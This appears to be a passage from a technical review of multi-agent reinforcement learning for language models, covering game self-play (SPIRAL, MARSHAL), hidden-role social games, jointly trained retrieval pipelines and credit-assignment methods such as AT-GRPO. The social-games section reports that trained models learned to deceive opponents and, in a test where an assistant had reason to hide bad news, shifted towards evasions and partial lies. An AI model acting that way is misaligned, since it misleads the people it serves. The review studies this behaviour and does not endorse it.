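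SPIRAL's game records suggest that some of what the model learned was how to follow the rules and answer in the required format, which would help on any benchmark. Before training, games between two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base lasted 1.69 moves on average, although winning Tic-Tac-Toe takes at least five. Most games must have ended early, presumably because a player made an invalid move. By the end of training, games lasted 9.55 moves. The base model also won only 17.5 percent of Tic-Tac-Toe games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, while a program that moved at random won 24.5 percent. Across six different games against Gemini, an instruction-tuned model with no game training won 57.6 percent of the time, almost as often as the SPIRAL model (59.5 percent).

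Another clue comes from combining SPIRAL with ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The averages for Qwen3-4B-Base on the same eight benchmarks were:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Games | 44.5 |
| Mathematics | 46.0 |
| Games, then mathematics | 46.5 |
| Mathematics, then games | 48.1 |

(The last figure is the average of the printed scores; the table in the paper has 47.9.) Training on games and training on mathematics mostly produce the same improvement. If they taught separate skills, their gains of 10.5 and 12.0 points should roughly add up, but games added 0.5 points when they came first and 2.1 when they came second. The 2.1 points might be a real contribution from games, but we can't tell without a comparison that uses the same extra compute on mathematics.

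Research outside games shows that a model's existing ability can easily look like new learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29 at least once. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes experiments in which even random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math, though other model families benefited less consistently. This matters for SPIRAL because its largest gains are in Qwen models.

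Liu and colleagues argue that their runs against fixed and random opponents rule out an effect of this kind, since those runs also rewarded the model for playing but didn't raise its average. This argument is reasonable but indirect, because changing the opponent also changes the games. A cleaner control would keep self-play but pick the winner at random, and the paper doesn't include one. *Play to Generalize* (2025) ran a similar control on a single model learning visual games. When it replaced the correct moves with random ones, the model showed no significant gain, so the content of the reward mattered in that setting.

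A later rerun of SPIRAL found a smaller effect. In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran the official code on Qwen3-4B-Base. The average score on the same eight benchmarks rose from 33.1 to 37.5, a gain of 4.4 points compared with 10.5 in the original. The score on one competition set, AMC-23, fell from 50 to 45 percent, a difference of only two questions. The rerun is not a close replication, because it used about 30 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 200 in the original, and Feng and colleagues were comparing SPIRAL with their own method. But it suggests that the size of the gain depends heavily on the training setup.

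The method has GPT-4 score the reasoning in a sample of the games and gives the remaining games the average score. The trainer multiplies each game's advantage by a score for how abstract the reasoning is and adds a small reward if the reasoning develops from turn to turn. This raised the average to 43.3, but it requires an outside judge, which games were supposed to make unnecessary.

The most informative test so far is *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which separated the effect of imitating good reasoning from the effect of self-play. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on Qwen3-32B's play in the three SPIRAL games, then continued with SPIRAL's self-play. Imitation raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 60.6. Training on the same amount of Qwen3-32B's reasoning about ordinary problems instead of games raised it to 60.8. When the researchers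 removed the reasoning and kept only the moves, using a larger set of games, the average fell to 28.8. The benefit of imitation therefore came from Qwen3-32B's written reasoning, and the three simple games were no better a source of it than ordinary problems.

Self-play then added 1.9 points for Qwen3-4B-Base, 0.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base, 0.2 for Mistral-Nemo and 1.1 for GLM-4-9B. These gains are much closer to SPIRAL's results on tuned models than on base models. The most likely explanation is that most of SPIRAL's ten-point gain came from teaching base models to reason at length and answer properly, and that self-play adds perhaps one or two points beyond that.

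More varied games may help more. Li and colleagues had a language model write 26 new two-player games, checked each against a second, independent implementation, and produced 336 variants. Training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate play on these games raised its score to 62.5, and self-play raised it further to 64.9. But SPIRAL's role-conditioned baselines worked badly with so many games. A run visits each variant only a few times, so the moving average for that variant is usually out of date. Benchmark scores peaked early and then fell well below where they had started.

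Their replacement estimates the expected result from two sources. If a variant has $K$ other games in the batch with an average result $\bar{y}$, and $m$ is a prediction based on how similar variants have turned out, the baseline is

$$b = \frac{K\bar{y} + \kappa m}{K + \kappa}$$

with $\kappa = 4$. Suppose four other games average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1. The baseline is then (2 + 0.4)/8 = 0.3. With more games in the batch it would move towards 0.5, and with fewer towards 0.1. The method also subtracts an estimate of how good the current position is, so a player gets less credit for winning from a position that was already strong.

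### Cooperative games and turn-level credit: MARSHAL

SPIRAL tested its models alone. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) examined whether self-play also makes a model a better member of a group. It trained Qwen3-4B, already a reasoning model, on Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker and a small version of Hanabi. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and depend on hints from their partners. Both players receive a point for each card that either plays correctly, so the game is not zero-sum.

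These points arrive during the game, which makes it possible to give different turns different credit. If $r_j$ is the reward at turn $j$ and the game has $K$ turns, turn $k$ receives the advantage

$$A_k = R_k - \text{mean}(\mathbf{R}^p), \qquad R_k = \sum_{j=k}^{K} r_j$$

Here $R_k$ is the sum of the player's rewards from turn $k$ onwards, and $\mathbf{R}^p$ is the collection of these sums for player $p$ across all games of that type in the batch. A move therefore gets no credit for rewards received before it. Taking the mean separately for each player serves the same purpose as SPIRAL's role-conditioned baseline.

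*DeepSeekMath* had proposed the opposite order, normalising each reward before adding them up, which subtracts the average reward once for every remaining turn. Suppose the average turn earns 0.5 points, and two games each have 2 points still to come, one over two turns and the other over four. Ignoring the division by the standard deviation, the shorter game gets an advantage of 2 − 1 = 1 and the longer one 2 − 2 = 0. Training would steer the model away from long games even when the extra turns don't reduce its total reward. MARSHAL adds the rewards before normalising, so both games get the same advantage.

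MARSHAL's baseline is still crude because it ignores how far the game has progressed. The small version of Hanabi has at most four points, and few remain by the last turn, so even a perfect final move can get a negative advantage. This adds noise to the updates, which a value model could reduce.

In an ablation, Yuan and colleagues removed these features one at a time. The model trained only on Tic-Tac-Toe saw its score on a harder version of Hanabi fall from 29.75 to 19.05 without turn-level advantages and to 21.72 without separate means for the two players. The model trained on Hanabi itself lost only about two points without separate means, as we would expect, because both players get the same reward in that game. Removing a feature sometimes improved results. For example, the Tic-Tac-Toe model did better at Kuhn Poker without turn-level advantages.

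Yuan and colleagues also found that self-play generalised better than training against a fixed expert. A model trained against a Tic-Tac-Toe expert did better than the self-play model at Tic-Tac-Toe but worse at Connect Four and Hanabi. A model trained against a Kuhn Poker expert scored zero on every other game, including another kind of poker. Zeros in so many games suggest that the model had stopped producing usable moves, so the result is weaker evidence about exploiting an opponent than it may appear.

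To test for better teamwork, the researchers put the trained models into two existing multi-agent systems without further training. In MAD, two agents argue about an answer before a judge. In AutoGen, an assistant works on the problem with a second agent. The averages over seven mathematics and science benchmarks were:

| Setting | Qwen3-4B | SPIRAL | MARSHAL, trained on all three games |
|---|---|---|---|
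| One agent | 60.74 | 63.75 | 62.79 |
| MAD | 72.45 | 73.41 | 75.96 |
| AutoGen | 79.14 | 80.05 | 82.15 |

MARSHAL scores slightly lower than SPIRAL when the models work alone but higher in both multi-agent systems, as we would expect if its training specifically improved interaction. But the differences are small, and the main results have no error bars. The largest reported gain, 10 points on the AIME competition in AutoGen, amounts to three questions out of 30. Scores also can't be compared across settings. On a set of algebra questions, the original Qwen3-4B scored 39.8 percent alone and 80.7 percent in MAD, a gap so large that it probably reflects a difference in how the tests were run.

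Yuan and colleagues claim that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games prepare it for AutoGen. The debate scores offer some support, since the models trained on Tic-Tac-Toe and poker, both competitive, scored 75.0 and 74.5 in MAD, while the model trained on Hanabi, a cooperative game, scored 73.7. There is little evidence for the claim about AutoGen, where the poker and Hanabi models tied at 81.54. Their analysis of failures on graduate-level science questions in MAD is more persuasive. Interaction failures, such as ignoring the other agent's message or drifting off the task, fell by 11.5 percent, compared with about 7 percent for formatting errors and similar problems.

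### Social games with hidden roles

SPIRAL and MARSHAL both use two-player games. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026) trained models on games for four to six players in which a hidden minority tries to avoid detection. In Werewolves, for example, two werewolves secretly kill a villager each night, and the survivors discuss and vote each day on whom to execute. The rules still decide the winner, but players win mostly by persuading others and working out who is lying.

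The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on winning play by stronger models. They then trained it with GRPO in one seat, with frozen copies of the fine-tuned model as its teammates and Gemma-3-27B on the opposing side. They played each starting deal eight times and compared the results. Because the model had the same role in all eight games, the group average was already a role-specific baseline.

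The final tests used three games from training and three new ones, with the trained model playing a whole team against Gemma. The win rates were:

| | Trained games | New games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 33.3 | 38.6 |
| After fine-tuning on winning play | 56.7 | 39.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 54.4 |

The improvement is reliable on the trained games but not on new ones. On the trained games, a second run reached 81.4 percent, and ten shorter-batch runs averaged 75.0. On new games, the second run's win rate rose to 51.4 percent after 60 steps and then fell to 38.1, below the level before reinforcement learning. Continuing the first run from 180 to 240 steps also lowered its win rate on new games, from 54.4 to 44.7 percent. The researchers chose the 180-step version because it did best on the new games, so the 54.4 percent figure is optimistic. The ten shorter-batch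 runs, which were not selected this way, averaged 45.8 percent on new games, so a gain of about six points is a safer estimate than fifteen.

Self-play did worst here. With one model playing both teams, the win rate on trained games rose to 68.6 percent in 40 steps, but training collapsed near step 90, even after a restart. The model's responses grew until they reached the length limit, the opposite of what happened in SPIRAL's collapse. The self-play runs calculated advantages separately for each team, so separate baselines are evidently not enough to keep self-play stable. Training a whole team against Gemma was stable and matched single-seat training on the trained games, but its win rate on new games was only about 47 percent.

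A fixed opponent therefore gave better results than self-play, contrary to what SPIRAL and MARSHAL found. The fine-tuned model could already win more than half of its games against Gemma, so it received useful rewards from the start, which SPIRAL's base model didn't. However, it learned to deceive Gemma in particular. He and colleagues also tested it in cross-play against Qwen3.8-27B, which it hadn't trained against. When the model played as the majority, its win rate against Qwen rose from 40.8 to 57.2 percent, about the same gain as against Gemma. When it played as the hidden minority, its win rate rose from 51.9 to 74.4 percent against Gemma but stayed at 37.5 percent against Qwen.

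The game records show that the majority learned to share information and vote together, sometimes by copying each other. In one game, the villagers repeated a teammate's speech word for word, and a villager named Shirley repeated its claim that other players were targeting Shirley. The hidden players told fewer outright lies but accused innocent players more often, in 34 percent of their speeches, up from 22 percent, perhaps because the other players can't check an accusation against the record. A similar shift occurred outside the games, in a test where an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. After 240 steps, outright falsehoods fell from 47 to 31 percent of conversations, while evasions and partial lies rose from 27 to 45 percent. The share of truthful conversations did not change significantly.

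Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, also trained one player among fixed models and found that rewarding only wins and losses worked poorly. In Werewolf, the trained player's average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended near 0.38. Rewarding a narrower skill worked better. When Qwen2.5-7B was rewarded for identifying each player's hidden team in the game Avalon, its accuracy rose from about 55 to 78 percent.

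The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues report rewards during training, which vary with the roles and games drawn at each step, whereas He and colleagues tested every version of their model on the same 720 deals. They also started with a model that had already learned from winning play. When a model already plays competently, its wins are more likely to be due to its own moves, so the trainer can learn more from the result of each game.

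## Training a retrieval pipeline as a team: MMOA-RAG

A language model that answers without looking anything up has no information about events after its training, and its answers sometimes contain invented facts. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) reduces both problems by searching a collection such as Wikipedia and putting the documents it finds in the model's context before the model answers. Many systems add steps around the search, such as rewriting the question into simpler queries or discarding unhelpful documents.

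Developers usually train each step separately, so a step can do well by its own measure and still make the answer worse. For example, a retriever trained on human judgements of relevance may favour documents that are on the right topic but don't contain the answer. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained three of the steps together and rewarded each one for the quality of the final answer. They call the method MMOA-RAG and describe it in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

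### Three agents and one score

A query rewriter turns the question into sub-questions, and a retriever finds ten documents, divided among the sub-questions. A selector picks the useful documents, and a generator writes the answer. The rewriter, selector and generator are the same Llama-3-8B model with different prompts. The retriever is a separate search model, Contriever, which stays frozen and counts as part of the environment. Each question is one interaction, in which each agent takes one turn.

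All three agents receive the F1 score of the final answer, which measures how many words it shares with the reference answer. If $p$ is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and $r$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

A wrong answer can earn a substantial reward. For example, one question in the paper asks what the University of Vermont men's soccer team's conference was called from 1988 to 1996. The reference answer is "the North Atlantic Conference". The wrong answer "Yankee Conference" shares one word with it. Ignoring "the", $p$ is 1/2 and $r$ is 1/3, so this answer scores 0.4.

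Each agent also has its own penalty for breaking a rule:

| Agent | What it sees | What it may write | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | The question | Any text | −0.5 for more than four sub-questions |
| Selector | The question and ten documents | Only the digits 0 to 9, "Document" and commas | −1 for repeating a document or using the wrong format |
| Generator | The question and the selected documents | Any text | −0.5 for an answer that is too long |

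Suppose the final answer scores 0.5. A rewriter that produced five sub-questions receives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and a selector that listed one document twice receives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The generator receives 0.5 if its answer is short enough. Each penalty applies only to the agent that broke the rule, but all three agents share the answer's score, so the rewriter and selector also lose reward when the generator draws a wrong answer from a good document.

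### Warm start and joint update

Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of each role. The rewriter learned from an existing set of rewritten questions and the generator from reference answers. The selector learned from cruder labels, which marked a document as useful if it contained any word from the question or the reference answer, apart from very common words. For the Vermont question, any page that mentions Vermont or a conference would qualify. The researchers wanted an easy way to teach the output format and relied on joint training to improve the selector's choices.

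The joint stage uses multi-agent PPO. If agent $i$ sees $o_i$ and writes $y_i$, it receives this reward at the last token of its output:

$$F_1 + P_i - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid o_i)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_i \mid o_i)}$$

$P_i$ is the agent's penalty, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model after the warm start, and the last term is the usual penalty for drifting from that model, weighted by $\beta$, which is between 0.06 and 0.2. Training sums PPO's clipped objective over all three agents and updates their shared weights. In the paper's equations, the value model receives only each agent's own situation, so the method is closer to independent PPO with a shared reward and shared weights than to standard multi-agent PPO.

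### Results, and the part left frozen

The tests used three sets of questions. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA contain questions that need facts from more than one document, while AmbigQA's usually need only one. The F1 scores were:

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 31.18 | 29.47 | 33.42 |
| Plain RAG, fine-tuned generator | 44.49 | 43.36 | 44.36 |
| Best baseline | 46.49 | 44.51 | 45.92 |
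| MMOA-RAG | 48.29 | 46.40 | 48.59 |

The best baseline on the first two sets was RetRobust, which fine-tunes the generator on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant documents. On AmbigQA it was Rewrite-Retrieve-Read, which uses reinforcement learning to train only the rewriter. MMOA-RAG led by about two to three points on all three sets, though the paper gives no error bars. When trained on HotpotQA and tested on AmbigQA, MMOA-RAG also did best, scoring 45.62 compared with 44.08 for RetRobust.

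The Vermont question shows how joint training can change an answer. After the warm start alone, the rewriter produced one sub-question, about which conference the team plays in. None of the ten documents retrieved contained the old name. The selector kept eight of them, and the generator incorrectly answered "Yankee Conference". After joint training, the rewriter added a second sub-question, "name of the conference from 1988 to 1996". This search found a document with the right name, the selector picked only that document, and the generator answered correctly. But finding it was partly luck, because the new sub-question doesn't mention Vermont or the team, and the same search also returned pages about conferences in Oregon and California.

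The frozen retriever mattered more than the joint training. Chen and colleagues also tested their systems with two stronger retrievers, without retraining the agents, and MMOA-RAG's lead over the best baseline shrank to between 0.3 and 1.4 points of F1. With one of these retrievers, E5, plain RAG scored 55.51 on HotpotQA, 11 points more than with Contriever. Training all three agents with Contriever had added only 3.8 points to plain RAG. E5 also helped more than joint training on the other two datasets.

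### Joint training or better training of one part?

To test whether all three agents need joint training, the researchers excluded one agent at a time from training. Training all three gave the best results on every dataset. Excluding the selector hurt performance least, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the generator had learned to ignore unhelpful documents by itself. On AmbigQA, excluding the generator hurt performance most and also slowed training. These comparisons are a little hard to interpret because the agents share weights. Even when the selector's data is left out, updates for the other agents also change the selector, and the paper doesn't explain whether the excluded agent kept its old weights.

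A second experiment removed an agent from the pipeline altogether:

| Agents in the pipeline | HotpotQA, warm start | HotpotQA, joint training | 2WikiMultihopQA, warm start | 2WikiMultihopQA, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter, selector, generator | 44.69 | 48.29 | 42.97 | 46.40 |
| Selector, generator | 43.14 | 47.07 | 42.40 | 45.25 |
| Rewriter, generator | 45.00 | 47.94 | 42.91 | 46.19 |

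On HotpotQA, adding the selector lowered the score by 0.31 points before joint training and raised it by 0.35 afterwards. We would expect this if separately trained parts interfere with each other and joint training fixes it, but the effect is tiny. The selector also had the crudest labels of any agent, so it might have just needed better training. On AmbigQA, the selector added about one point after joint training.

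Training with reinforcement learning helped in every version of the pipeline, and every version included the generator. The baselines that used PPO applied it to the rewriter or the selector and trained the generator with supervised learning. The results therefore support training several parts over training only the rewriter or only the selector. But no experiment trained the generator alone with the F1 reward, which would have been the most useful comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gain would remain. Training only the generator would take less time, because training time grows in proportion to the number of agents.

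### From fixed pipelines to search agents

MMOA-RAG searches only once, so one query can't use the answer to another. This is why the second Vermont query couldn't name the conference. Search agents remove this limit. In *Search-R1* (2025), a single model reasons, writes a query when it needs information, reads the results, and repeats this until it answers. Reinforcement learning produced an average relative improvement over RAG baselines of 41 percent for one model and 20 percent for another. *ReSearch* (2025) trains a similar agent with GRPO, without examples of reasoning to imitate.

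*MAO-ARAG* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps separate roles but trains a 7-billion-parameter planner to choose the steps, such as splitting a question, rewriting it, searching and selecting documents. A frozen GPT-4o-mini carries out every step except the search. The planner's reward is the F1 score minus penalties for cost and invalid plans, although the cost penalty was zero in the main results. Training the planner raised the average F1 on seven question sets from 44.38 to 52.91. With the same GPT-4o-mini, MMOA-RAG's fixed sequence of steps scored 39.28, below plain RAG's 43.94. Extra steps can evidently make answers worse when the model hasn't been trained to carry them out.

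In *JADE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches by training the planner and the agents that carry out its plans together. One set of weights plays all the roles, and PPO trains it on a shared reward, again F1 minus costs, with a separate penalty for any agent that breaks the required format. All the systems in this comparison used Qwen2.5-7B:

| System | What training updates | Average F1 on seven sets |
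|---|---|---|
| MMOA-RAG | Three agents in a fixed order | 45.57 |
| Search-R1 | One agent that plans, searches and answers | 43.91 |
| MAO-ARAG | Only the planner | 41.22 |
| JADE | The planner and the other agents | 53.86 |

Choosing the steps helped mainly on questions that need several facts, where JADE led MMOA-RAG by 13.3 points, compared with 1.6 points on questions that need only one. JADE also replicated MMOA-RAG's finding about the selector, with a larger effect. Adding a selector lowered the average score across two question sets from 41.74 to 41.13 when the agents were frozen, but raised it from 57.10 to 58.24 after joint training.

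JADE's 12.6-point lead over MAO-ARAG doesn't isolate the effect of joint training, because it compares trained agents with untrained ones. A fairer test would compare JADE with agents that were trained separately and then combined. The paper also reports that, under the same planner, the trained 7-billion-parameter agents scored 58.24 and a frozen GPT-4o scored 56.82. However, that planner had learned to work with the smaller agents. F1 also gives higher scores to answers worded like the reference, which the smaller agents had been trained to produce and GPT-4o hadn't.

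A shared reward blames a searcher that finds the right document when another agent then gives the wrong answer. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, avoid this with DAC, a method for training a searcher and a generator. During training, the generator may decline to answer. A program checks whether the evidence is sufficient, mainly by looking for the reference answer in the documents, and the rewards are:

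| Evidence | Generator's response | Searcher's reward | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Correct answer | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient | Wrong answer | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficient | Declines | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Declines | 0 | 1 |
| Insufficient | Any answer | 0 | 0 |

The searcher therefore learns to find evidence that the current generator will use. The generator may learn to decline too often, because declining is easier than answering from messy evidence. To prevent this, the trainer adds irrelevant documents to some sufficient sets, so the generator has to practise answering from these mixed sets.

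On seven question sets, DAC gave exactly the reference answer 42.3 percent of the time with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 39.6 percent for the single-agent Search-R1. With Qwen3-8B, DAC scored 47.2 percent and Search-R1 45.6. When the researchers rewarded the searcher only for correct final answers, DAC's average with Qwen3-8B fell to 45.6, the same as Search-R1's, so splitting the work between two roles gave no advantage here without the more specific reward. Leaving out the added irrelevant documents lowered the average more, to 44.6.

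DAC's main runs used one set of weights for both roles, as MMOA-RAG does. In a smaller test with adapters, a shared adapter did slightly better early in training, but separate adapters finished ahead. MMOA-RAG had argued that sharing weights did no harm with only three agents. Its evidence was that its system beat other methods, but it never compared shared weights with separate ones.

Some multi-agent systems did worse than a single agent when Park, Cho and Lee reran them. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) reports that its system, M-ASK, consistently beat earlier methods, but in the rerun M-ASK averaged 35.1 percent with Qwen2.5-7B, below the single-agent Search-R1. Researchers may tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, which could bias both results.

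For longer research on the live web, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, trained a main agent and a search agent as separate 30-billion-parameter models. If its output is in a valid format, the search agent receives

$$0.1 + 0.4\, r_{\text{main}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{expert}}$$

where $r_{\text{main}}$ is the reward for the main agent's correct answer and $r_{\text{expert}}$ is a language model's rating of the search agent's own work. An excellent search followed by a wrong answer earns 0.6, and so does a search rated 0.2 followed by a correct one. Training both agents gave better results on three benchmarks than training only the main agent, and in training the single-agent version earned the lowest rewards. But the two-agent system used 64 GPUs and the single agent 32, so the comparison with one agent isn't an equal one.

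The document collection can also distort these comparisons. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many of these experiments use, including MAO-ARAG's. Of the study's 9,000 training questions, 3,321 needed documents that the collection didn't contain. Adding the missing documents raised scores by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between the four single-agent training methods the study compared. Across five combinations of model and search format, rewarding only the final answer gave the best average in three, ahead of methods that also tried to credit individual searches.

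The missing documents also affected what the agents learned. During training, the Search-R1 agent still answered 1,697 of the 3,321 questions correctly at least once, presumably from memory. For 866 of these, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so GRPO reinforced whatever searches preceded a lucky guess. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) addresses the opposite case, where all attempts score the same and GRPO doesn't reinforce the better searches. It compares two remedies: adding a retrieval score to the reward for the whole attempt, and giving the credit only to the search that found the evidence.

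## Dividing credit among agents in different roles: AT-GRPO and Dr. MAS

GRPO scores an output by comparing it with other outputs for the same prompt. In a team, this comparison can fail in two ways. After the first message, each agent works from its own role prompt and what its partners wrote, so two outputs rarely share a prompt. Agents with different jobs can also have very different average rewards, so a single baseline may suit none of them. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) addresses the first problem with AT-GRPO. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second.

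### When no two prompts match

Suppose a coder and a tester work on one problem over several rounds, and the trainer samples four complete runs. In the first round, the coder has the same prompt in all four runs, so the trainer can compare its programs fairly. In the second round, the prompt also contains the coder's earlier program, the tester's test and the result of running the test on the program, so it can differ between runs. The coder may only have to fix a small error in one run but have to start again in another.

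If the trainer compares only outputs with identical prompts, every group after the first round has a single member. That member's reward equals the group's mean, so its advantage is zero and it provides no training signal. If the trainer instead compares all four second-round programs, the coder with the easy repair gets a high advantage partly because its task was easier.

### AT-GRPO: branching at every message

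AT-GRPO creates valid groups by branching each time an agent acts:

1. The agent writes four candidate outputs from the same prompt.
2. The trainer scores each candidate and computes GRPO advantages within this group of four.
3. The candidate with the highest reward goes into the transcript, and the next agent responds to it.
4. This continues for up to four rounds, or until the task is finished.
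5. The trainer sends each group to the model that plays that agent and updates the model with the usual clipped objective.

Each candidate's reward combines a team reward with a local reward for the agent's own job:

$$r_{t,i} = \alpha\, r^{\text{team}}_t + r^{\text{loc}}_{t,i}$$

with $\alpha = 1$ in the experiments. For coding, the team reward is the share $p$ of reference tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward is 0.1 for a program that compiles, 0.1 for one that runs without crashing, and $0.8p$. A program that compiles and runs therefore earns $0.2 + 1.8p$ in total. If the four candidates pass all, half, half and none of the tests, they earn 2.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 0.2, and their advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The tester then works with the first program.

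The trainer now compares candidates fairly, but only on what it can measure immediately. When the tester writes its four candidates, the program is already fixed, so the team reward is the same for all four and cancels when the trainer subtracts the mean. The tester learns only from its local reward, which depends mainly on whether a reference program passes its tests. It gets no extra credit for a test that helps the coder find a bug in the next round.

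Zhao and colleagues justify this by assuming that a candidate with a higher immediate score is never worse in the long run. They prove that picking the top-scoring candidate is then optimal, though they also treat candidates with equal scores as equally good. The assumption is reasonable for complete programs but less so for route planning, where the way around a wall may first lead away from the goal. In their route-planning task, the team reward measures progress by distance on the grid and gives nothing for such a detour. The planner's local reward compensates by checking each move against a true shortest path.

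Picking the best of four candidates also makes the training transcripts better than those the agents will see in use, when each agent writes only one output.

### What AT-GRPO improved

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, without long reasoning. Three of the tasks were puzzles: Sudoku on a four-by-four grid, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) on a six-by-six grid, and Plan-Path, which asks for a route across a ten-by-ten grid. For these, a tool agent wrote and ran Python code, and a plan agent checked the output and gave the final answer. For coding, the team was a coder and a tester. For mathematics, one agent reasoned in words and the other wrote Python. The 8B model's scores, in percent, were:

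| | Sudoku | Sokoban | Plan-Path | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, untrained | 48.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 22.8 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| One agent, GRPO | 54.0 | 14.0 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 12.1 | 18.3 |
| Team, untrained | 72.0 | 16.0 | 71.0 | 28.0 | 17.6 | 36.6 |
| Team, plain GRPO | 99.0 | 30.0 | 96.0 | 24.2 | 10.3 | 33.3 |
| Team, AT-GRPO, shared weights | 99.5 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 30.3 | 18.1 | 50.0 |
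| Team, AT-GRPO, separate weights | 99.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 33.1 | 18.1 | 57.0 |

The paper's main result is that accuracy on planning tasks rose from 14.0–47.0 percent with single-agent reinforcement learning to 96.0–99.5 percent with the team. The lower range leaves out Sudoku, on which the trained single agent scored 54.0 percent. The single agent also had to choose its moves without the tool agent's code, so the gain does not come from teamwork alone.

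A team trained with plain GRPO did just as well on Sudoku and Plan-Path, so most of the improvement doesn't come from AT-GRPO. AT-GRPO made a large difference only on Sokoban, where it raised accuracy from 30 percent to 96 or 98. In the paper's example, the untrained plan agent received a valid path for the box but followed it itself and walked into a wall. After training, it walked round behind the box and pushed. With the 1.7B model, AT-GRPO instead improved Plan-Path from 82 percent to 96 or 97, but no version solved more than 11.5 percent of the Sokoban puzzles.

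On coding and mathematics, plain GRPO often made the 8B team worse than before training. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to comparing outputs from different histories. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO also lowered the single agent's CodeContests score from 15.8 to 12.1. That agent answered in one turn, so comparing its outputs was valid. The experiments also don't separate the effect of the new groups from that of continuing with the best of four candidates.

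The detailed local rewards mattered little for the puzzles. When the trainer rewarded only success and correct formatting, AT-GRPO with the 8B model still scored 99.5 on Sudoku, 93 on Sokoban and 89 on Plan-Path. In these tasks, an agent can write out a whole solution in one message, so the environment can check success immediately. This suits AT-GRPO because it scores each message separately.

One experiment compares agents trained together with agents trained separately and then combined, a comparison missing from JADE's results. On Plan-Path with the 1.7B model, two agents trained separately scored 11.0 and 14.5 percent alone and 16.0 percent as a team, while agents trained together scored 96.0 percent. The gap is far too large to be noise, but route planning with code may be an unusually favourable case, because one agent's output is useless until the other learns to read it.

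AT-GRPO also beat two earlier methods, but partly because it used a different team of agents. On GSM8K with Phi-3-mini, MAPoRL's trained agents scored 81.0 percent. AT-GRPO's pair, one of which could run code, scored 84.4 percent before training and 88.7 percent after. On CodeContests with Qwen2.5-7B, CURE scored 25.9 percent, while AT-GRPO's coder and tester scored 30.3 percent before training and 34.2 percent after. Training therefore accounts for about half of AT-GRPO's lead in both cases.

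Adding agents brought no clear benefit. The ordinary two-agent team reached at least 50.0 percent accuracy on AIME 2024 with an 8B model. With the same model, a larger version with several reasoners, several tool users and a judge rose to 47.7 percent with seven agents, while plain GRPO levelled off at 34.1 percent.

### Shared or separate weights

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the choice between shared and separate weights depends on how different the roles are. Writing programs and writing tests are quite different jobs, and separate weights did better at both model sizes. Averaged over three coding benchmarks, the lead was 2.4 points for the 1.7B model and 1.2 for the 8B model. (The paper gives 3.05 for the smaller model, which matches the average only if one benchmark, APPS, is left out.)

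In mathematics the roles overlap more, because an agent that writes code to solve a problem must also reason about it. The 1.7B model scored 39.6 percent on OlympiadBench with shared weights and 35.2 with separate ones, which fits the explanation. The 8B results don't fit it, because separate weights led by 7.0 points on AIME 2024 and 4.8 on AIME 2025, and the two versions were almost equal on OlympiadBench. Each AIME competition has only 30 problems, so the first lead amounts to about two questions and the second to one or two.

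Separate training produces specialists. When the researchers swapped the two trained 1.7B models on Plan-Path, so that each played the other's role, accuracy fell from 96.0 to 6.0 percent. Part of this drop may come from the different output formats, since one role has to write a program and the other a list of moves.

### A baseline pooled over unequal agents

The second fault appears when the trainer applies one advantage to every message in a run. Suppose a team attempts one task ten times and succeeds five times, so the pooled mean reward is 0.5. A checker joins only when the draft looks doubtful, which happens in five runs. The team succeeds in one of those, so the checker's average reward is 0.2. The checker may still be doing its job well if all five of those runs would have failed without it.

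The pooled standard deviation is 0.5, and the standard deviation of the checker's own rewards is 0.4. Its advantages are therefore:

| Result of a run with the checker | Share of its runs | Pooled baseline | Checker's own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | +1 | +2 |
| Failure | 80% | −1 | −0.5 |
| Average | | −0.6 | 0 |

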